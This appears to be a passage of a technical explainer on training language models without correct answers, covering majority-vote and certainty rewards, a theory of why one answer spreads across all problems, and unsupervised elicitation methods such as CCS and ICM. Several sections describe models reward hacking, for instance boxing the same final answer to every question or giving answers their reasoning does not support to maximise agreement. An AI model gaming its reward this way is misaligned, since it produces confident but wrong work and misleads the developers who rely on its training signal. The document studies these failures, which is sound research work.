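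A high value earlier in training is less reassuring, because scattered errors also produce it. Label accuracy, the share of questions on which the vote picks the correct answer, doesn't have this problem. But both measures require an answer key for at least a sample of the training problems.

Without any correct answers, a trainer has to rely on other signs of failure. A sudden jump in the KL divergence accompanied the SRT collapse. The trainer can detect the failure caused by rewarding whole-sequence probability by tracking response length, and can detect padding by counting repeated phrases. For the boxed 1s and 0s, the trainer could count how many different final answers the model gives across a varied set of questions.

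Token entropy is a poor warning sign by itself. It fell in He and colleagues' majority-vote run but was very high after the SRT collapse, because the model's text was close to random even though its final answer hardly varied. Entropy over final answers would have been near zero after that collapse, but it would also be near zero for a model that reliably solved every problem.

Another check is whether the reasoning supports the answer. The April 2026 study used OpenAI's o3 model to rate each response's reasoning as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with its final answer, regardless of whether that answer was correct. On a sample of 16 responses, o3's ratings agreed substantially with those of two other models (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 and 0.65). A judge like this should detect that a derivation of 68.4 grams doesn't support an answer of 0. It would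 miss a coherent mistake, such as working from left to right in 8 − 2 × 3 and answering 18, because the steps lead to the answer.

### Model families and earlier training

He et al. also trained several models from the Qwen and Llama families with a majority-vote reward on DAPO. The table shows how some of the models differed. A vote reward of 1 means that all the rollouts agree.

| Model | Earlier training | Result with a majority vote |
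|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | General text | Reward accuracy near 0 by step 200 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Also trained to follow instructions | Vote reward of 1 by step 180 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Also trained on mathematical text | Vote reward stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fine-tuned on written-out reasoning | Reward accuracy stayed above 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General text | Failed by step 40 |
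| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Fine-tuned on example responses | Improved, then collapsed |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Trained to follow instructions | Collapsed, but later than the other Llama models |

He and colleagues conclude that Qwen models are fundamentally more stable. But two of the four Qwen models in the table quickly reached full agreement, so being a Qwen model did not guarantee stability. The two stable models had both received extra training in mathematics or reasoning. DeepSeek built its distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the mathematical text or the written-out reasoning made it stable. Extra mathematical training helped less in the Llama family, where the models specialised in mathematics lasted longer than the base model but still collapsed before those fine-tuned on responses or instructions.

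The April 2026 study found a similar pattern. With majority voting, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved without a later collapse, on both mathematics and science. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on mathematics as its training reward rose.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* links this difference to how quickly a model reaches its maximum training reward. When trained on eight mathematics problems with correct answers, the Llama model came within 1% of its maximum after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. By then, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 10.8 percentage points for Llama and 29.7 for Qwen. The Llama model also more often gave correct answers that its reasoning didn't support. The researchers infer that it was memorising answers instead of learning how to solve problems.

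The researchers tested whether earlier training caused the difference by preparing several versions of Llama-3.2-3B before training them with a majority vote. They first trained some versions on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned the models on 43,500 problems, using the full reasoning for some models and only the final solution for others.

The versions trained on full reasoning improved when trained further with majority-vote rewards, and the one that had also received the mathematical text improved most. Those trained only on final solutions made no substantial gains, even with the mathematical text. The standard instruction-tuned Llama model stayed the same or got worse. Because all these versions share an architecture, comparing them gives better evidence for the role of earlier training than comparing Llama with Qwen.

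However, this preparation used correct answers, because the researchers kept only reasoning examples whose final answers were right. Majority voting then worked better on a model that had already learned from checked solutions, so the result doesn't show that a weak model can reach that point by itself.

### Larger models and other subjects

The largest model in these experiments is Qwen3-14B-Base, from the 2025 SRT study. When the reward came from a majority vote, its accuracy held up on MATH, gave mixed results on the AIME problems and collapsed on DAPO. These results roughly match those for the 7-billion-parameter model, so doubling the size didn't remove the problem. The two 2026 studies used models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

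Within that range, larger models may even collapse sooner. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable for much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and that a 3-billion-parameter version of OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, remained stable for about 40 steps longer than the 8-billion-parameter version. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the pseudo-labels, but the larger models may simply have changed faster under the same training settings. Two pairs are also too few to establish a trend or to extrapolate safely to models a hundred times larger.

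The number of steps before collapse transfers even less well. SRT sampled 512 rollouts per step, 32 for each of 16 problems. He and colleagues also sampled 512, but with eight for each of 64 problems, and they used different models. In a version of the test designed to cause early collapse, seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families took between 14 and 195 steps to collapse. A developer can't assume that 500 or 1,000 steps is a safe limit for another model.

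Nearly all the evidence on majority voting comes from problems with short final answers that a program can extract, a format that lets a model answer any question with a boxed 1 or 0. The science results show that the failure isn't confined to mathematics, but they don't show how voting would work on tasks such as essay writing, where it is harder to decide whether two responses agree. Certainty rewards can be computed for any text, so models trained on them could still become brief or repetitive on such tasks. It is unknown how soon this would happen or how much it would harm the writing.

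How hard the problems are for the model may matter more than size or subject. In He and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-1.7B-Base got at best about a tenth of its AIME 2024 attempts right, so it was learning from votes on many problems it could rarely solve. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* conjectures that collapse comes sooner on harder problems because giving consistent answers is then much easier than learning to solve them. Collapse came sooner on DAPO than on MATH, which fits this idea. A stronger model might therefore train safely on DAPO for longer. But developers have most reason to use consistency rewards on questions nobody can answer for them, and many of those will be hard for the stronger model too.

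## Why does one answer spread to every problem?

Sharpening makes a model more certain of its most common answer to each question. If those answers differ from question to question before training, they should still differ afterwards. So sharpening alone doesn't explain why a model would box 0 for both the sucrose question and the wheel question, or why the SRT model answered 1 to everything.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 7,500 MATH problems and counted the different final answers in each training batch. The count fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave the same answer to every problem in a batch, and then did so in one batch after another.

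### Small and large training sets

The number of training problems affects whether a model collapses. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on random subsets of DAPO. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the model saw each problem far more often when the subset was small.

| Problems in the subset | Times the model saw each problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
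| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | about 38 | Reward hacking |
| 2,048 | about 9 | Reward hacking |
| 8,192 | about 2 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | about 1 | Reward hacking |

The researchers repeated the training runs for the three smallest problem sets with three random seeds. The model never collapsed when trained on 32 problems and always did when trained on 512. Repetition can't be the main cause, because the model trained on each of the 32 problems 600 times without collapsing.

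He and colleagues suggest that a small set leads to local overfitting, where the model becomes certain of its answers to those particular problems and changes little otherwise. A large set requires changes to more of the parameters, which shift the whole policy. In support, they report a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512. (The figure is probably an average per token. A divergence of 0.057 over whole responses would let an answer become certain only if its probability had started at about 0.94.)

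This is weak evidence for their explanation, because they measured the divergence on each run's own training problems. They would need to measure it on other problems to tell a local change from a global one. Stable accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 after training on small sets is better evidence that the changes were local.

Training on a small set of problems doesn't always protect a model whose votes are mostly wrong. It did in the earlier experiment, where He and colleagues used 32 such problems, but not when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong, and agreement approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero. This could happen if the model settled on a different wrong answer for each problem, without any answer spreading to the others.

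### How a shared preference grows

Local overfitting doesn't explain why a larger set should favour one answer. Ding suggests that the cause is parameter changes that affect all of a model's answers in the same way, for instance by making it prefer short answers or a particular number. *JURY-RL* points out that a model can maximise agreement without being correct by repeatedly putting a common symbol in the answer box. A general preference for that symbol would be an example of such a change.

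Ding's model has N problems, each with two possible answers, which we can call yes and no. If p is the probability of yes, the logit z = ln(p/(1 − p)) is positive when the policy favours yes, negative when it favours no, and 0 when it is undecided. The logit for problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ affects only that problem, v affects them all, and λ sets how strongly v affects each one. At the start, half the problems lean towards yes and half towards no, all by the same amount a.

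With three rollouts per vote, the average push from training on one problem is the drift given earlier, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1). It is positive for problems that lean towards yes and negative for those that lean towards no. In a perfectly balanced set, the pushes cancel, so v doesn't change. But sampling noise soon shifts v slightly, and the next table shows what happens if that shift raises every logit by 0.1.

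| Starting logits | Drifts before the shift | Drifts after the shift | Average drift after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and −0.5 | +0.058 and −0.058 | +0.067 and −0.047 | +0.010 |
| +2 and −2 | +0.080 and −0.080 | +0.076 and −0.084 | −0.004 |

In the first row, the shift towards yes strengthens the drift on problems that already favour yes and weakens it on the others. The average push is now towards yes, so the shift grows. In the second row, the same shift produces an average push back towards no, so the shift shrinks.

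The difference comes from the shape of F. As a problem moves away from an even split, its drift strengthens until the logit reaches about 1.32, where the preferred answer has a probability of 0.79. Beyond that point the votes are so often unanimous that the drift weakens. Problems on which the model is undecided therefore amplify a shared preference, while those on which it is already confident suppress it.

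### The critical number of problems

Training also makes each problem more decided, so the shared preference has only a limited time to grow. On average, each update changes a logit at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² F̄

where η is the learning rate and F̄ is the average drift over all the problems. The first term is ordinary sharpening. It is divided by N because a problem appears in fewer batches when there are more problems to train on. The second term comes from v and doesn't shrink as N grows, because every batch updates v, whichever problems it contains. The coupling λ is squared because it determines both how much each problem changes v and how much v then changes each logit.

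To find which process wins, let w be a small shift shared by all the logits, and let F′ be the slope of F. The size of each problem's own preference, a, grows at the rate (η/N)F(a), while w grows at the rate ηλ²F′(a)w. Dividing the second rate by the first removes time from the calculation:

d(ln w)/da = λ²N × F′(a)/F(a)

Adding up this growth from the starting value of a to the edge of the undecided range gives a total increase in ln w of λ²N ln[F*/F(a)]. Here F* is the maximum drift, about 0.096. If the shift starts at size δ, it must grow to roughly 1 to reverse the problems that favour the other answer, so ln w must increase by ln(1/δ). Setting the two increases equal gives the critical number of problems:

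N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

As an illustration, suppose that a is 0.5, λ is 0.1 and δ is 0.01. The starting drift F(a) is 0.0576, so ln[F*/F(a)] is 0.514, and

N_c ≈ 4.61 / (0.01 × 0.514) ≈ 900.

Doubling λ to 0.2 lowers the critical number to about 220. These values are illustrative, not measured from a language model. The formula somewhat overestimates the critical number, because a shift smaller than 1 is enough to reverse a weak preference. When Ding solved the equations numerically for the same a and δ, the required increase in ln w was 3.60 instead of 4.61, which lowers the estimate from 900 to about 700.

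The model fits two of the findings by He and colleagues. With few problems, each one has time to become decided within 600 steps, before the shared preference grows large, but with thousands, most are still undecided when the shared preference dominates. The model also predicts that AI models that start out less confident will collapse at smaller dataset sizes, which is consistent with the faster failure of base models that start with higher entropy. In the model, if every problem starts with a logit above 1.32 or below −1.32, the shared preference shrinks from the start, and collapse does not occur however many problems there are.

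### Testing the formula in simulations

Ding simulated the two-answer model with random batches, sampled answers and majority votes. The initial majority was correct on 80% of the problems. A run counted as collapsed if more than three quarters of the problems ended up favouring the same answer.

With λ at 0.1 and a at 0.5, half the runs with about 536 problems collapsed. That number is below the formula's 900, partly because training keeps adding noise to the shared preference. In collapsed runs, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Runs with fewer problems kept roughly their initial accuracy.

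The critical number changed as predicted when Ding varied the settings:

- Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60.
- Raising the batch size from 8 to 128 only roughly doubled it, from 355 to 765.
- When every problem started with a logit of at least 1.4 in either direction, no answer changed, even in runs ten times as long.

With GRPO, larger votes raised the critical number from 548 with three rollouts to 1,557 with 16. In the model, a larger vote can both raise this number and speed up collapse, which fits the earlier finding that Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed sooner with more rollouts. Undecided problems sharpen faster and so leave the undecided range sooner, but the shared preference also grows faster per update. At an even split and a fixed learning rate, it grows almost twice as fast with five rollouts as with three. More rollouts should therefore bring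 collapse sooner on a dataset far above the critical size.

The simulations also included a second kind of coupling, which protects against collapse. Training on one problem makes the model more certain of its existing answers to the others, whether yes or no, so all the problems leave the undecided range sooner. When this coupling was strong enough, no run collapsed, even with 32,768 problems. In these simulations, larger datasets are therefore dangerous only when the push towards one answer is strong enough relative to the protective coupling.

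### Removing the shared direction from a network

The simulations assume that one parameter moves all the answers together. To test whether a similar mechanism operates in a neural network, Ding trained small Transformers, networks with the same basic architecture as language models. Given six digits, each network had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. The networks first trained briefly on correct answers, reaching 82% to 92% accuracy, and then on majority votes of three.

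An ordinary network can favour one answer on every input. For comparison, Ding built an antisymmetric version. It runs the network on the original digits and again with the two halves swapped, then subtracts the second output from the first. Any change that raises both outputs equally cancels out, so the network has almost no way to shift all its answers in the same direction.

The antisymmetric network didn't collapse in any of 168 runs. But its design also builds in the fact that swapping the halves reverses the correct answer, and it strengthens the protective coupling. Either could have prevented collapse. Ding therefore added a shared bias that left the protective coupling almost unchanged. With a strong enough bias, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse in a small network.

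The ordinary network also behaved broadly as the theory predicts. In one set of runs, none of six collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the network less confident, increased the number of collapses from 29 to 37 out of 42.

### Rewarding varied answers

An obvious response to collapse, where every problem gets the same answer, is to reward variety across problems. Ding added a bonus for the entropy of the average answer distribution in each batch. If the possible answers are yes and no, the bonus is largest when the average probability of yes is 0.5. The model can still be certain of each answer, as long as about half are yes and half are no.

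The theory predicts that a bonus weight above 0.5 will always suppress the shared preference when each vote uses three rollouts. In the simulations, no run with a weight of at least 0.5 collapsed, and accuracy stayed close to its initial level.

The bonus also prevented a single answer from taking over in the small Transformer. Seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, but none of 24 did when its weight was 0.5 or more. Accuracy still fell to about chance. The networks confidently answered yes to about half the inputs and no to the rest, following a rule that had little to do with the sums. No simple feature of the input matched that rule more than 58% of the time.

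The bonus had blocked only one shared direction, the one that pushes every input towards the same answer. A parameter change can also push half the inputs towards yes and the other half towards no, which leaves the average answer balanced. The ordinary network had several such directions, and the strongest was about a third as strong as the push towards a single answer. Once the bonus suppressed that push, the others could grow. Counting the different answers in a batch would detect the original collapse to one answer, but not this split between yes and no.

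The bonus also assumes that the correct answers are balanced, which Ding ensured in this task. With unsolved problems, a developer wouldn't know how often each answer should appear.

### Does the same thing happen in language models?

Ding's paper is a single-author preprint and includes no tests on pretrained language models. The policies it studies choose from a short list of answers without writing any reasoning, so the paper can't explain why one model derives the right result before boxing 0 while another produces random text. It also doesn't predict the critical size observed for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which is between 128 and 512 problems, because that would require measuring the model's confidence and coupling.

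Even in the small Transformers, such measurements gave poor predictions. Ding measured the coupling in each network before majority-vote training and used it to predict whether most runs would collapse. The predictions were right for 71% of the combinations of network settings and dataset size, but always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%. The average predicted probability of collapse was 46%, while 71% of runs collapsed. In one ordinary network, the shared preference was predicted to grow very little, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

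The predictions were more useful for ranking risk. A randomly chosen collapsed run had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen stable one 87% of the time, mostly because the method correctly predicted that the antisymmetric networks were safe. Some errors arise because training changes the coupling. In one antisymmetric network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass through the data. The coupling changed much less in the ordinary networks, so this doesn't explain the errors there.

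Other experiments confirm that training a language model on one problem strongly affects its answers to others. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared how much a small update on one prompt changes the model's output on that prompt and on others. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an update changed the output on its own prompt only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as the output on another prompt. With 64 to 128 prompts in a batch, a prompt's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output.

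Most of this influence probably doesn't push every answer in the same direction. If it did, a ratio of 1.8 would correspond to a λ² of about 1.25 in Ding's model and, with the other illustrative values unchanged, the critical number would be about seven problems. He and colleagues found that the same language model was stable with 128 problems, though the comparison is rough. Much of the influence between problems may be harmless or even helpful.

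The labels themselves don't seem to create a shared error early in training. Wilson and colleagues compared updates based on majority votes with updates based on correct answers. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from different prompts pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they largely cancelled across a batch of 256. The majority answer was wrong for 76 prompts in the first batch, but the combined update still made the correct answer more likely for 82% of them. This helps explain how training on wrong votes can improve accuracy.

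In the same experiments, the type of error mattered more than the number of errors. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards made the update weaker but didn't change its expected direction. When the researchers reversed the same share by a fixed rule, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, the errors no longer cancelled out.

These results are compatible with Ding's account, in which the shared preference starts very small. But Wilson and colleagues compared errors at the start of training and after 10 and 20 steps, which is too early to show whether errors align as a model approaches collapse.

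That alignment may develop through the updates to the answer tokens. Ye and colleagues argue that a majority-vote reward directly strengthens common answer tokens, regardless of the question or the reasoning before them. A model could then derive the correct result and still give 0 as its final answer. When they excluded the answer tokens from the updates, training remained stable on all three models they tested. However, they also replaced the majority vote with a reward based on how often each answer appeared, and added a reward for using the right answer format, so the comparison with ordinary majority voting doesn't isolate the effect of excluding the answer tokens.

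## Can coherence among labels identify the true ones?

A majority vote compares a model's answers to a single question. Some methods instead compare its judgements on many questions, in the hope that true judgements fit together better than false ones. The model usually labels each statement in a set as true or false. As with final answers, many of these tests have a useless solution, which is to give every statement the same label.

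Researchers call this approach unsupervised elicitation. It assumes that a pretrained model already has a concept such as truth or mathematical correctness, and that the developer only needs to find it.

### A statement and its negation

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing a text, instead of what the model writes. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher gives the model one text ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". The researcher then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the final word would be the most obvious difference within each pair.

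A probe, which is a small classifier that takes activations as input, gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises the sum of two losses over all the questions:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. But a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5 also has a consistency loss of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. The confidence loss penalizes such a probe by 0.25 per question. For a probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is only 0.01, and the total loss is zero only if one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

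Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly. It also remained accurate when the prompt led a model to give wrong answers, so the model's internal states seemed to contain the right answer even when its output was false. However, swapping p⁺ and p⁻ changes neither loss, so the losses don't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave more than 50% accuracy, which requires knowing some of the answers.

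### Other features pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the losses are no better at distinguishing truth from other features. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Now let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The losses are

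[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0 and min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide 100 questions into "Yes" and "No", and each gets a perfect score. A probe that only detects whether a question has an even number of words therefore gets a perfect score too.

The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them. CCS uses a linear probe, which can only detect features that correspond to a direction in the activations, and having an even number of words may not be such a feature. Among the features that do correspond to a direction, which one the probe finds depends on which is most prominent. Truth might be the most prominent, but the losses don't ensure that it is.

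Farquhar and colleagues tested which feature training would find, using film reviews that the probe should classify as positive or negative. They added a sentence to each prompt giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, the probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict whether the review was positive. Methods that look for the main differences between activations, without a consistency loss, did the same.

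This prompt was an extreme case, because it described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The researchers also point out that the probe may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the text matched the one in Alice's opinion. But in a subtler test, the prompt showed only that Alice answered wrongly whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. It didn't include her opinion on the example being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave her wrong answers on texts about companies, though they differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting values. The methods without a consistency loss mostly gave the right answers.

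In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave a probability of over 95% that CCS would not directly help align AI systems, and 70% that consistency-based methods in general would not. They expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, since this helps predict text. Those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so more consistency tests wouldn't necessarily exclude them.

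### Internal Coherence Maximization

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025, revised January 2026), Wen, Ankner and colleagues tried to narrow the choice using the language model's own predictions. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together and then fine-tunes the model on them.

ICM scores a set D of labelled examples in two ways. The first, mutual predictability, measures how well the model predicts each label yᵢ when its prompt contains all the other examples with their labels:

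P(D) = Σ log P_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

This is high if the labels follow a pattern that the model can recognise. The second part, I(D), counts contradictions. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct, and response A can't be better than response B if B is better than A. The total score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α is a weight that the researchers initially set to 50.

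Each part excludes labellings that the other allows. Labelling everything True is highly predictable, but is contradictory if the set contains opposing statements. Tossing a coin to decide which of two opposing statements is true avoids contradictions, but makes the labels unpredictable. But the mathematics rule forbids only labelling two opposing statements True, so a set labelled entirely False would satisfy both parts, as with the looser rule in the Meiji example.

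### Four statements

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements like these:

1. Lying is less harmful than honesty.
2. Honesty is less harmful than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is less harmful than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is less harmful than cheating on software tests.

There are 16 possible labellings. If exactly one statement in each opposing pair must be true, four remain. The next table shows scores for three of these four and for the all-True labelling, based on invented probabilities.

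| Labels for 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Contradictory pairs | Probability of each label given the others | P(D) | U(D), with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0 | 0.95 | −0.21 | −10.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0 | 0.70 | −1.43 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0 | 0.50 | −2.77 | −138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | 2 | 0.97 | −0.12 | −10.1 |

The third row labels both honesty and cheating as harmless. No single idea of harm explains both labels, so the labels are hard to predict from one another. The second row reverses every label in the first and is just as orderly. Logical constraints can't distinguish those two rows, because swapping True and False breaks none of them. The first row scores higher only because the model already associates "harmful" more strongly with lying than with honesty.

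The all-True labelling has the highest score of the four, despite its contradictions. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so the two pairs lower the score by 4 points in total, but it multiplies predictability by 50, so even a small difference in predictability outweighs that penalty. Wen and colleagues likewise found in practice that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

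### How the search works

The number of possible labellings doubles with each added statement, so ICM can't try them all. It uses a version of simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to avoid getting stuck:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label. Favour unlabelled examples that have a logical connection to labelled ones.
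3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try each consistent pair of labels for the two statements and keep the pair with the highest score.
5. Accept the change if it raises U(D). If it lowers U(D) by an amount Δ, accept it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls as the search continues.

The last step favours easy examples. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a new label lowers the score unless it makes other labels easier to predict. With α at 50 and no effect on the other labels, a label that the model gives a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 points. Under the paper's temperature schedule, the search would accept that label 59% of the time at the first step and 5% at the hundredth. For a label with a probability of 0.6, the chances at those steps are 8% and less than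 one in a million.

### How close ICM came to correct labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks with pretrained Llama 3.1 models that had received no further training. In GSM8K verification, the model judges whether a proposed solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether an answer is true, and the questions were chosen because people often get them wrong. In Alpaca, it judges which of two responses to a user is more helpful and harmless. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

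| Task | Model, untrained | CCS | Fine-tuned on ICM labels | Fine-tuned on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The reference labels for the first two tasks are the benchmarks' correct answers. For Alpaca, they come from one human annotator per pair, while the test labels are the majority choice of four people. ICM's advantage on Alpaca therefore means that its choices matched the majority's slightly more often than those of a model trained on individual judgements.

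The constraints mattered most on Alpaca, where without them the search almost always gave every example the same label. On TruthfulQA this rarely happened, and removing the constraints lowered accuracy only moderately.

The researchers also used a faster version of ICM to train a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet, then trained an assistant with that reward model. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety, but lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they don't directly measure whether the assistant's answers were true.

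ICM did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked Llama to judge which of two poems was better, without mentioning this preference. They conclude that ICM can elicit only concepts that are "salient", or prominent, in the pretrained model. The rule about the sun is simple, and a model could easily learn it from a few correct labels, but many other rules about poems are equally simple, and nothing in the search favored this one.

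### Simpler methods do almost as well

ICM's results would be better evidence for coherence if simpler methods couldn't match them. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested whether simpler methods could, using the same datasets, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026).

The simplest method put examples with random labels in the prompt. On Alpaca, one such example brought accuracy to within one percentage point of the accuracy with correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, four examples raised accuracy by about 10 and 13 points compared with a prompt that had no examples. Random labels contain no information about which statements are true, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what kind of task it faced.

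Another method took the model's first guesses, removed contradictions by keeping the answer the model was more confident in, and fine-tuned the model on the result. On Alpaca and GSM8K, this almost matched fine-tuning on reference labels, without a search for mutual predictability. On TruthfulQA, the researchers needed an extra step to improve accuracy. They used bootstrapping, which means putting the model's own predictions in the next prompt as examples and repeating the process. Bootstrapping may indirectly increase mutual predictability, so the comparison doesn't show that ICM's search for it is useless.

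The TruthfulQA result also has a flaw. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for that dataset uses information about which answers to a question share the same correct label. For example, several incompatible answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government are all false. The rule requires the model to label them all True or all False, so if it recognises one as absurd, it also labels the others correctly. Some of ICM's 90.9% may therefore come from this information about the correct labels.

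The researchers also had trouble reproducing ICM's results with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. When the task was to guess an author's gender from a blog post, accuracy reached 65% and then drifted down to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same as in the original experiments. As with SRT, a developer would need correct answers to know when accuracy had peaked.

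Because of these problems, Shrivastava and colleagues had to compare their methods with ICM's published figures. The original prompts ended with an unnecessary space, which may have lowered those figures, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to ICM. ICM also needed far more computation, because the model has to predict every label again at each step. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

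With over ten times as many examples, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 points, but most of the simple unsupervised methods gained nothing or fell to 50–55% within two passes through the data. Keeping the labels fixed prevented the fall, as it had in the experiments with majority voting. The comparison didn't include ICM on the larger datasets.

### When another feature is more prominent

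In all of these tests, about half the statements were true, each had a definite answer, and no other feature stood out more than correctness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these convenient conditions one at a time. They tested CCS, several other probes, and bootstrapping, which they used in place of ICM because it was similarly accurate and took much less compute.

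The first experiments added misleading features to GSM8K solutions. When the prompt contained a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. They lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of grammatical tense. The loss seems to depend on how much a feature stands out to the model.

A second test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked the model whether each statement was factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only some combinations of many probes avoided this. When the prompt asked about political leaning, the labels from all the methods matched the leaning. The labels therefore depended more on how prominent a feature was than on how the prompt was worded.

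Unequal numbers of true and false examples also caused problems. In one task, the methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on data in which at least 99% of the examples were safe. No method without labels scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A probe trained on correctly labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

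Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the opinions. The methods scored both with about equal confidence. Combining several probes, or adding labelled easy examples, helped in some of these tests, but no combination worked reliably.

The study doesn't show that ICM would fail in the same ways, since ICM's logical constraints and search might help. But ICM also relies on what is prominent to the model, and the kind of constraints it uses wouldn't stop labels from following political leaning.

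### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of what these methods have in common. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where each probability comes from the pretrained model after it has seen the earlier answers. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set.

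An efficient code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for something with probability p. A set of answers with coherence χ therefore takes about −χ bits to describe to someone who has the same model, so the most coherent answers are those with the shortest description. If the model gives each of 1,000 labels a probability of 0.5, the description takes 1,000 bits. If the model predicts each label from the earlier ones with probability 0.95, the description takes 74 bits.

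The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set made by choosing the most likely answer to each question. In the paper's example, people choose sauces for burgers and chips. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, and four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on chips, have a probability of 0.175 each. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent choice, at 1.74 bits against 2.51 for each of the others. Yet mustard is more common than mayonnaise on burgers, with a probability of 0.35, and ketchup is equally common on chips.

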